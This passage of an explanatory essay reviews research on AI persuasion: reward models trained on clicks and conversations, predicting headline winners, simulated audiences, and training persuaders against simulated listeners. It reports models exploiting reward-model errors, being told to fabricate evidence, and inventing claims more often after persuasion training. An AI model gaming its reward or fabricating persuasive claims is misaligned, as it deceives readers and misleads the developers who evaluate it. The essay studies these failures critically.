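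The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more. Given this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The researchers also looked for the combination of model, instruction, personal information and reward model that would persuade people most. They used different parts of the data to choose the best conditions and to measure their effect, so luck should not have inflated the result. The effect was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations in the best conditions contained 22.5 factual claims on average, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate. Those in the average condition contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

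The AI's gains in persuasiveness don't seem to come from its false claims. Among models that made the same number of claims, those that got more of them wrong were not more persuasive. The researchers also told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth, and it was no more persuasive than when it had to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

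If inaccuracy is mostly a by-product of making many claims, developers could penalise false claims without making their models much less persuasive. But training on people's reactions doesn't penalise errors that listeners fail to notice.

### Training on clicks

Facebook records whether people click on the advertisements they see, so its owner, Meta, has far more reactions to learn from than any survey could supply. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they used these records to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They are all current or former Meta employees. They trained the model in three steps:

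1. They collected pairs of texts. Many advertisers had already written several texts for the same advertisement, with the same image and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. They ended up with about 7 million pairs, all written by people, and each text had at least 2,000 views.

2. They trained a reward model to give each text a score, r. The difference between two scores determines the probability that the first text beats the second:

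   P(text 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The researchers also tried predicting each text's click-through rate (CTR) directly, but that worked less well for ranking similar texts.

3. They used the scores for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The language model rewrites an advertisement, the reward model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of:

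   score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the starting model, and β and α set the size of the penalties. The reward model is reliable only for texts like those it learned from, so the drift penalty discourages strange texts that happen to score well. The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write too much.

Even with these penalties, the scores kept rising after the writing started getting worse. The model began to produce repetitive or irrelevant text because it had learned to exploit errors in the reward model rather than to attract more clicks. Jiang and colleagues decided when to stop training by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and by asking a few people which texts they preferred. They therefore needed a little more human feedback to make good use of the feedback they already had.

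On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher recorded CTR about 57% of the time, barely better than chance. But in many pairs, that text was probably not the better one. Suppose two texts have true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views. The better text will have the higher recorded CTR only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would seem to be wrong in over a third of such cases. Facebook's system also shows versions more often if they seem to be doing well, and may show different versions to different people, so these comparisons are less reliable than those from a randomised test.

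Weak predictions can still be useful when training uses them millions of times. In a ten-week test from February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to get suggestions from either AdLlama or the imitation model it had started as, which had learned to copy rewrites by contractors and a larger language model. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03), at about 3.3% of views compared with about 3.1%. The standard error implies a confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be negligible or twice the estimate. A simpler comparison of total clicks and views gave a gain of 13%.

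The imitation model is a good comparison for measuring what the click records added, but a weak one for judging whether AI needs them. Both models were built on Llama 2, a small model that was already out of date by the end of the trial. A better general model might have written equally good advertisements without learning from clicks. The 2025 persuasion experiments also suggest this, since the reward model helped the lightly trained open models much more than the commercial ones.

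The trial also can't show that training on old reactions replaces message testing, because testing continued in both groups. Advertisers could run up to five versions of each text, and Facebook's system kept showing the ones that got the most clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions for about the same number of advertisements, so the system had more to choose from. Some of the higher CTR may have come from this extra selection rather than better writing. But advertisers could also edit or ignore the suggestions, which would make the measured gain smaller than the true difference between the models' texts.

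### Can developers collect the feedback once?

Each of these systems learned from a single batch of reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues collected theirs between December 2024 and mid-January 2025, and the reward model was still choosing better replies between March and May. It also worked with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, even though the batch included no conversations with either model. The gain can therefore last a few months without repeated feedback.

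But this was an easy test of whether the feedback stays useful over time, because the later experiments covered almost the same political issues as the original batch. That batch included about 37 conversations on each of the 697 most widely used issues, so the reward model had already learned from reactions to arguments about the policies it was later used on. A reward model trained only on national politics might do much worse on a local measure such as Measure B, even a week later.

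General lessons probably last longer than specific ones. The newer models that beat elite debaters still used the facts instruction, though a different one might have worked better by then. Lessons about particular elections go out of date sooner, as the 2018 advertisements showed. A reward model that had learned which accusations hurt a candidate might be useful for only a few weeks.

Records can also become less useful when the AI changes. A batch of reactions to human advertisements or to an older model's writing contains few examples of what a newer model might write. Jiang and colleagues describe their training as a single round, and expect that feeding back the results of AI-written advertisements would help the model keep up with trends and discover new styles. This feedback would also correct the errors that their model had learned to exploit. A model can improve only so much from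 one batch before the scores become unreliable and further progress needs new reactions.

Developers could find out when old feedback stops helping without collecting a whole new batch, by switching the reward model off for a random half of conversations and comparing the results. With a standard deviation of 16 points, about 1,500 conversations, less than 3% of the number in the original batch, would give them an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.3 pp. For a gain of 0.63 pp, the average in commercial models, they would need about 20,000, so checking the best models could take over a third as many conversations as the original batch.

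## Can AI predict which message will work?

The reward models that chose replies and rewrote advertisements already predicted reactions, since they scored texts that nobody had read yet. If these predictions were accurate enough, a campaign could skip message testing and use the highest-scoring draft.

A prompted model predicts which message will work using only its ordinary training, its instructions and the texts to compare. An outcome-trained model has also learned from records of how audiences reacted to earlier messages. If prompted models predict well, AI may be able to choose its messages without new human reactions. If only outcome-trained models do, somebody still has to collect the records, though perhaps only once.

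### Which headline will get more clicks?

The best data for comparing the two kinds of model come from Upworthy, a US website that tried several headlines on most of its articles. Upworthy randomly assigned visitors to different versions and recorded how often it showed each one and how often people clicked. The Upworthy Research Archive contains 32,487 of these experiments, from January 2013 to April 2015. Randomisation was faulty from late June 2013 to early January 2014, so careful users exclude those months.

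In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained models on Upworthy tests from before October 2014 and evaluated them on later ones. From each later test, they took two headlines that had been shown with the same article, image and opening paragraph, and the models had to pick the one with the higher click-through rate (CTR). Random guessing would get about 1,446 of the 2,892 pairs right.

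| Predictor | Learned from Upworthy clicks? | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | No | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | No | 72.1% |
| Simple statistical classifier | Yes | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained | Yes | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | Yes | 86.5% |

Qwen3 is a family of open models, and the 8B version has 8 billion adjustable numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 is a much more capable commercial model from Anthropic. The 8B model did little better than guessing before it was trained on clicks, and much better than Opus afterward. Even a model one-thirteenth the size of the 8B model beat every prompted model that Jung and An tried.

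To train the 8B model, the researchers listed the headlines for an article as options A, B, C and so on, and asked which one readers had clicked the most. They then adjusted the model until the probabilities it gave to the letters matched each headline's share of the click rates. If three headlines had click rates of 1%, 1% and 2%, the targets were 25%, 25% and 50%. A second method, which used the raw numbers of views and clicks, was right 87.4% of the time, which was not clearly better than the first method.

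One pair of headlines was about Batman. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." got clicks from 1.20% of the people who saw it, compared with 0.27% for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Opus and the untrained 8B model chose the second headline, and the trained model chose the first.

Better prompting didn't close the gap. Opus was right 73.7% of the time on a subset of 600 pairs when it reasoned at length and took a majority vote over five attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, got 71.2% on the full set when its prompt included the ten most similar training pairs and their results.

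The archive is public, so the models may have seen these headlines before. Jung and An gave the untrained 8B model the first half of 600 headlines, and it completed only 0.17% of them exactly. Its recall was no better for winners than for losers. Training might still have drawn on a vaguer memory of the headlines, but any such memory had hardly helped the model predict the winners before training.

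### What do the prompted models get wrong?

Headlines with a question mark tended to lose, with a correlation of −0.17 between having one and winning. The untrained 8B model tended to pick them (+0.08). Opus tended to avoid them, but less than half as strongly as readers did (−0.07). The trained 8B model's picks closely matched readers' clicks, at −0.18.

In the records, headlines that asked questions tended to get fewer clicks. A model might predict the opposite from the usual advice about headlines, since a question is an obvious way to make people curious. But the correlation doesn't show that removing a question mark would increase clicks, because headlines that ask questions also differ in other ways.

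The 8B model was almost as accurate when trained on half the data as on all of it. It was right 77.8% of the time with a random quarter of the training data and 84.5% with half. Using all of it added only two percentage points.

Headline records also stayed useful for at least a year and a half. When Jung and An trained the simple classifier only on tests from before late June 2013 and tried it on headlines from 2015, its accuracy fell by 3.3 points. More than half of that loss came from having less data, since training on an equally small sample of recent tests lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points. By contrast, the features of campaign advertisements stopped predicting their effects between 2018 and 2020.

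### How much of the gain from testing does a prediction keep?

Choosing by prediction keeps a share of the gain from a perfect test equal to ρ, the correlation between predicted and true scores. Pair accuracy, p, implies a correlation if predicted and true scores follow a joint bell curve. The difference between two headlines' predictions then has a correlation of ρ with the difference between their true scores, and the two differences have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Rearranging gives:

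ρ = sin(π(p − ½))

Suppose an article has ten possible headlines whose click-through rates average 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A perfect test would find the best headline, which would have a click-through rate of about 1.31% on average.

| Predictor | Pair accuracy | Implied correlation | CTR of the chosen headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0 | 1.00% |
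| 8B, prompted | 53.7% | 0.12 | 1.04% |
| Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% | 0.64 | 1.20% |
| 8B, trained | 86.5% | 0.91 | 1.28% |

These correlations are too high because Jung and An scored only the two headlines from each test whose click rates differed most reliably, and dropped the third of tests that had no statistically significant difference. Larger differences are easier to predict. Opus was right 77.5% of the time in the third of pairs with the largest gaps, compared with 67.3% in the third with the smallest.

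A rough correction is possible. Upworthy's tests had about four headlines each, and the best and worst of four are typically about two spreads apart. For a pair whose true scores are d spreads apart, the chance of a correct prediction is:

p = Φ(ρd/√(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. If every pair had a gap of two spreads, the correlations would be about 0.07 for the prompted 8B model, 0.38 for Opus and 0.61 for the trained 8B model. In the example, Opus would then choose a headline with a CTR of 1.12% and the trained model one with 1.19%.

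Jung and An also scored the trained model on all the later tests, including the close ones. It picked the headline with the highest recorded CTR 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Some of the recorded winners in close tests had probably won by luck, so this score is an imperfect measure of the model's skill.

Predictions with a correlation of ρ are as good as a live test with a standard error of τ√(1/ρ² − 1), where τ is the spread of true scores. At the corrected correlations, the trained model's predictions are as good as a test with about 1,500 views per headline, and Opus's are as good as one with about 400. A news site with a million views a day could run the larger test on ten headlines in 22 minutes, so it has little reason to rely on a model. A local paper with 5,000 views a day would need three days for the same test.

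### Does training on reactions always help this much?

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other kinds of behaviour, with Claude Sonnet as the prompted model.

- **News clicks.** The models had to choose which of the articles on a reader's screen the reader had clicked, and guessing would be right 21.8% of the time. Without information about the reader, Sonnet was right 28.7% of the time and the trained 8B model 31.0%. When the models could also see what the reader had clicked before, they scored 38.1% and 40.2%. On a fresh sample, Sonnet was slightly ahead, 38.6% to 38.1%.
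- **Watch time.** Sonnet scored 53.5% and the trained model 55.9% at predicting how long people would watch videos, both close to chance.
- **Likes on short videos.** The trained model did much better here, with 78% against 58% on 200 new videos when both had descriptions of the images as well as the title. But on an earlier set of videos, a rule that used only the length of the video was right 68.6% of the time, and the trained model's lead was no longer clear when the researchers compared videos of similar length.

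Training a model on people's reactions helps when the text largely determines those reactions. Two headlines for the same article differ only in their wording, so thousands of tests can teach a model which wording works. When the choice is between different articles, which appeal to different people, knowing what a reader has clicked before helps much more than training does. How long someone watches a video depends mostly on things other than its title.

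Leaflets for Measure B would resemble Upworthy's headlines in that they all argue for the same thing to the same town. But voters may have already heard the arguments and may soon hear the other side's reply. AI would also have to predict how the leaflets affect voters' opinions, which are harder to change than a decision to click.

### Is a crowd of simulated readers better than one forecaster?

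A campaign could also have a model play many different people and then count their reactions. This seems closer to a real test than a single forecast.

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared the two approaches on 190 Upworthy headline tests that each had a clear winner. In one approach, a model played ten characters based on American social media users of the time, and each character rated every headline three times. In the other, the model rated each headline 30 times as an ordinary reader with no particular identity.

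| Model | Panel of ten picked the winner | Generic reader picked the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

Both models did considerably worse with the panel. The gap remained when Maiorano dropped the months with faulty randomisation, though it became uncertain whether the panel made Gemini worse at ranking all the headlines, as opposed to picking the winner. This was only one panel, and it did better in a less carefully matched comparison on Reddit posts. Still, adding characters is not a reliable way to improve predictions. All ten characters run on the same model, so averaging their predictions doesn't cancel the errors they share.

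Even without personas, models predicted clicks less accurately when asked to choose as readers. Jung and An asked some models which headline had got more clicks and also which one they would click themselves. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy was 61.4% with the first question and 51.1% with the second, and Sonnet's was 68.0% and 65.5%. A model asked what it would click may choose the headline that sounds sensible, which isn't always the one people click.

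Persona-based predictions of other reactions online are also weak. In Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues' *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (2026), such agents had modest success, but Jung and An note that the agents did worse than a simple classifier based on word counts.

### Can AI predict changes in opinion?

The most encouraging evidence on opinions comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, the model received each study's design and answer scales, along with invented profiles that included age, education and party. To predict each effect, the researchers compared the simulated answers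 between conditions. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a later version published in *Nature* in July 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. It also did well on studies that weren't yet public when its training data ended, so it can't simply have remembered their results.

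The 0.85 correlation pools effects from very different experiments, while a campaign has to rank similar messages for the same cause. It therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 would give a campaign 85% of the benefit of testing. Suppose the messages in one experiment move people by 10, 11 and 12 points, and those in another move them by 0, 1 and 2. A model that predicts 11 for every message in the first experiment and 1 for every message in the second has a correlation of 0.99 with the true effects, but its predictions don't identify the best message in either experiment.

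The researchers' second dataset is more relevant. It has 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many ways of achieving the same goal. The correlations were lower there, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Matching experts is a modest achievement for ranking campaign messages, because experienced practitioners did barely better than chance at it.

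The 172 issue messages that those practitioners misjudged would be a good test for newer models, if the scoring allowed for noise in the measured effects. A good result would matter a great deal, because testing messages with surveys costs much more than testing them with clicks. If the spread of effects is 0.5 percentage points, a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 is as informative as a survey with 130 respondents per draft when individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, or 1,200 per draft when it is 30 points.

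Training on past experiments should help with opinions too. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The training improved the match between their best model's predictions and the distribution of people's answers by 36% in studies not used for training. But a model that matches the distribution well can still misjudge a half-point difference between two leaflets.

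*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the conclusions of 276 field experiments, which observe behaviour outside a survey. The more often the obvious conclusion was right, the less impressive that accuracy is.

### Do models overrate their own changes?

An AI that writes a message and predicts its effect might predict improvements that readers don't report. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this with opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal television network. They had a language model replace emotional words with milder ones, and asked 179 Republicans to rate how trustworthy the headlines were, whether they told the whole story and whether the reader would consider the view presented. The rewriting had no effect on any of the three ratings. But when six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini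 to GPT-5, simulated the same readers, all six predicted clear improvements.

A second experiment changed how the headlines framed the issue, and this time conservatives rated them higher on all three measures. The simulated readers mostly matched the direction of the effects but overstated some of them. Three of the models also predicted that liberals would react badly, but they didn't. All six predicted that the rewriting would work better on people who identified strongly with their party, but the real readers showed no such pattern.

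Feroz and Kunst measured trust in headlines, not persuasion, but the first experiment shows a serious way prediction can fail. A campaign that relied on the simulation would have adopted a change that had no effect. It could have made its wording milder over many rounds, improving the predicted score each time, without gaining any votes.

### What happens when AI simulates a whole A/B test?

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) tried to reproduce 67 marketing tests from a large online shop. For each test, they randomly chose 1,000 customers who had taken part and built an AI agent from each one's profile. Each agent saw both the old and new versions of a banner or similar item and decided whether to click.

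The simulation matched the real test on which version did better 70% of the time. Always predicting an improvement from the new version would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation also tended to predict improvements. With only 67 tests, the 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the simulation may have been no better than always choosing the new version.

The real results were also noisy. The researchers estimate that if the shop had repeated its tests, the second result would have agreed with the first about 69% of the time. Someone who knew the true effects would match the results more often, about 81% of the time if every test were equally noisy, but no predictor could get close to 100%. A set of tests like this can't show much about how good a predictor is, however many agents the researchers simulate.

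The simulated effects were much too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. To correct this, Hut and Masoero had the agents predict customers' clicks in the period before each test, compared those predictions with the customers' real clicks, and used the difference to adjust the simulated clicks. On 16 of the tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. Predicting no effect would probably have removed much of the error too, because the real effects were small. The correction shrinks exaggerated predictions but doesn't teach the agents which banner people prefer.

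The size of the predicted effects was wrong in other studies as well. GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments were about twice as large as the real effects, according to taz. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found the opposite error on Upworthy headlines, where raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the true effect. If all the predictions are off by the same factor, their order is still right, so a campaign can use them to choose a draft but not to decide whether the best draft is worth printing.

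### When can a simulated audience replace a real one?

Persson and colleagues at Spotify set out the conditions under which model responses give the correct effect on people. The model doesn't have to behave exactly like a person, because a developer can learn a conversion from old experiments in which both the model's responses and people's reactions are known. For example, if earlier leaflets with a simulated gain of 4 points actually gained 2 points, the conversion halves the simulated gain. On the Upworthy data, a flexible version of this conversion closed the gap between 39% and the true effect.

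The conversion gives the right answer for a new message under two conditions.

1. **Surrogacy.** The model's response has to capture everything about the message that affects people. Suppose two Measure B leaflets get identical simulated responses, but one has a photograph of a bus driver whom the whole town dislikes. The conversion would give both leaflets the same effect, and it would be wrong about one of them.

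2. **Comparability.** The relationship between the model's responses and people's reactions has to be the same as it was in the old experiments. If the bus company has just had a financial scandal, a leaflet that the model rates as highly as last year's may persuade far fewer people.

A developer can check the first condition on past experiments by testing whether the message people saw still helps predict the outcome once the model's response is known. But no check on old data can show that either condition will hold for a new message. Persson and colleagues therefore describe a test on models as "correct only by assumption", whereas a test on people is correct by design because messages are assigned at random. They add that the assumptions are hardest to defend where simulation would be most useful, such as for new kinds of message and long-term effects.

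They also recommend averaging several responses from the model for each simulated person, because a single response is partly random. Averaging reduces this randomness but doesn't correct the model's systematic errors. If the model overrates messages with question marks, the average of a thousand responses will overrate them too.

### Can predictions make real tests smaller?

Predictions can save people's time even if they aren't good enough to replace a test. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2025) combined prediction and testing for headlines. A language model first predicts each headline's click-through rate. An adaptive test then starts from these predictions, instead of treating all headlines as equally good, and corrects them as the clicks come in.

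On the Upworthy data, combining prediction with an adaptive test did better than using either alone, and better than running a fixed test and then using the winner. When there were few views to learn from, prediction alone beat both tests. With more views, the tests could gather useful evidence of their own. Starting with a prediction suits news, where an article may get most of its readers within hours.

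Predictions can also make an ordinary test more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies ways of doing this and of dividing a budget between people and predictions. In the simplest version, a model predicts each participant's answer from their profile, and the researchers analyse the differences between the real and predicted answers. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the answers, the test needs 25% fewer people. The test still compares randomly assigned people, so poor predictions waste money but don't bias the result. A campaign that already asks people's opinions beforehand would gain less, because those opinions predict the final answers better than a profile does.

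The saving could be much larger if an AI writes more drafts than a campaign can afford to test. For example, a presidential campaign might have a spread of 0.3 percentage points among its drafts, 717 people per tested draft, and a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects. The campaign could use the model to narrow a hundred drafts to ten, test those ten, and choose among them using both the predictions and the test results.

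| How the campaign chooses | People needed | Gain if σ = 10 | Gain if σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 10 drafts | 7,170 | 0.29 pp | 0.12 pp |
| Test 100 drafts | 71,700 | 0.47 pp | 0.19 pp |
| Predict 100 drafts, no test | 0 | 0.38 pp | 0.38 pp |
| Predict 100 drafts, test the best 10 | 7,170 | about 0.5 pp | about 0.4 pp |

With this mediocre predictor, a campaign would do better with 7,170 people than by testing all hundred drafts on 71,700. If individual answers vary a lot (σ = 30), the test adds almost nothing to the prediction, because 717 people per draft are too few to measure such small differences well.

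The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and one campaign would struggle to check it. The ten drafts the model kept should be about 0.26 pp better than the average draft. To detect a difference that small with 80% power, the campaign would need about 23,000 people in each of two groups, even if σ is only 10. So evidence that a predictor works for political messages would have to come from an archive of many campaigns' tests.

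## Can an AI improve its messages by practising on simulated people?

A campaign that picks the highest-scoring of ten drafts can do no better than the best of the ten. A developer can go further and use the predicted reactions to change the model that writes the drafts:

1. One model writes two or more versions of a message.
2. A second model plays the part of voters or customers, reads the versions and reacts.
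3. The developer trains the writer to produce more messages like the ones that got the best reactions.
4. The trained writer produces new versions, and the loop can start again.

A prompted model simulates people's reactions to the messages, and no real person reads them until after training, if at all. Reward models such as AdLlama's also score text that nobody has read, but they were trained on records of real clicks or conversations. If the AI persuades real people better after practising on simulated ones, it has improved without new human feedback.

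### Practising on simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

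GPT-4o mini simulated the audience, using 20 short biographies. Some are of fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. As each character, the model read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou tried two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the writer to imitate the message that most characters chose, and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each character had thought of the two messages. These comments may show which part of the chosen message appealed to the character, which the choice alone does not.

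The table gives the share of simulated contests that each trained model won against its untrained self, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

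They then tested the Llama model trained for sales with text feedback on real people. They showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the share in the simulation. The training used no real customers' reactions, so this is evidence that practice on simulated people can improve what a model writes for real ones.

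The reported p-value of 0.0002 overstates the strength of the evidence because it was calculated as if the 925 answers were independent, when they came from only 38 people and 49 products. If the trained model's true share varied between products with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 6 points instead of 3, and chance could barely explain the result.

The check also leaves most of the question open. Nobody bought anything or reported a change of opinion, and preferring one description to another doesn't show that either is persuasive. El and Zou didn't show people the campaign speeches or the social media posts, or train a model on real customers' choices for comparison, so nobody knows how much quality they lost by using simulated customers.

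### Did the messages become less honest?

Participants saw only the two descriptions, so they couldn't tell whether a description won by inventing something. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the source didn't mention the material. El and Zou had GPT-4o look for such problems in all the messages. These are the shares it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

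| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: numbers not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: numbers not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The paper's summary gives relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute ones. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024, which is within the variation between repeated runs of the checker. The summary also pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is harder to dismiss, because Qwen's posts with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49, but Llama's fell by 28.9% on the same task.

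El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, but unsupported numbers in campaign speeches did not increase on average. What a model learns therefore depends partly on how the developer describes the simulated audience. El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage a model from making things up, because they know things that aren't in the message.

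### Why is persuading another model weak evidence?

Many studies of this kind of training involve no human listeners. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to argue for claims taken from online debates and similar sources. The listener was Llama 3.1 8B, which gave its position on a seven-point scale. Reinforcement learning rewarded the persuader when the listener moved towards the persuader's side. Over three rounds of argument, the average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

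The trained persuader also did better with two listeners it had never practised on, so it hadn't merely learned the quirks of one listener. It moved Mistral 7B by up to 1.67 points, compared with 1.34 before training, and Qwen2.5 7B by 0.87, compared with 0.80. But all three listeners are language models trained on similar text to be agreeable and helpful, and they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

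The same results show how much depends on the listener. Before any training, the 3B model moved Mistral by 1.34 points, while DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable persuader, moved Llama by only 1.27. Comparing scores from different listeners can therefore make the weaker model look better. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable, but did not try to persuade them.

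*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. The persuader models acted as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and a larger model played the juror. When the juror's belief in conviction started at 10%, three messages from Qwen3 8B raised it by 37 points before training and by 86 points after training, to about 96%.

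People may change their minds more easily about an unfamiliar trial than about politics, but 86 points is over six times the effect the best AI systems had on people in the 2026 debating experiments. The methods were suspicious too. The trained models used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", and their fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with success against the simulated juror. In the 2025 experiments on real people, by contrast, less accurate models were no more persuasive than others that made as many claims.

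### How do simulated listeners differ from real ones?

A perfectly rational listener would revise a belief using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds they started with by the strength of the new evidence. People depart from this rule in several ways. One formula that covers some of them is:

new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears testimony that is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. A rational juror moves to even odds, or 50%. A juror with a β of 0.5 underreacts and reaches 33%, and one with a β of 2 overreacts and reaches 80%.

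Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found that large models come moderately close to Bayes' rule when they aren't told how to reason. The models still have biases, such as convicting more often when the strongest evidence of guilt came first. A model with one default way of reasoning also can't stand in for a population in which some people ignore inconvenient evidence and others overreact to it.

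The researchers therefore told models to follow particular versions of such formulas. To test whether this made the models more like real people, they estimated α and β from the verdicts in 446 historical court sessions. For the stronger models, this improved the match with real verdicts by roughly 4.7% to 9.1% compared with describing the judge as a character. In tests that again used models as listeners, persuaders that had practised on a mixture of listener types changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that had practised only on rational ones.

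Some differences between simulated and real people are cruder. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The repetition moved ordinary prompted listeners more than the arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the simulated listener by less than a point and the repetition moved it by 89 points. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the repeater came first or second against prompted listeners, ahead of most of the leading commercial models. They didn't test the repeater on people, but it seems very unlikely to persuade them more than GPT-5 would.

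Simulated people are also too willing to keep listening. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, tested this with 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At chosen points, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with what the customer had written. In one case, the customer had written "Busy", but the simulated customer asked "How much?" After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. After a neutral question, the two groups hardly differed.

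A sales agent that practised on these customers would learn to overestimate how well pitching works. Chen added to the model's instructions that customers could be bored or impatient. This made the simulated customers about right on average, but it made eventual buyers too reluctant, so the model still couldn't predict which customers would walk away.

### What happens when training finds the simulator's errors?

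Any simulator's score for a message depends on both what persuades real people and the simulator's mistakes. Training raises the score in whichever way is easiest, whether that means making messages more persuasive to real people or exploiting those mistakes.

Suppose a simulated audience favours headlines that ask questions, as the untrained 8B model did on Upworthy's tests. The simulated click-through rate is 0.1 percentage points higher for questions than for other headlines, while the rate among real readers is 0.1 points lower. The AI writer starts by using questions in 20% of its headlines. During training, it improves its wording a little and also learns to make every headline a question.

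| | Simulated click-through rate | Real click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Change from better wording | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Change from using questions every time | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| After training | 1.13% | 0.97% |

The developer sees a 13% improvement, and the publisher loses 3% of its clicks.

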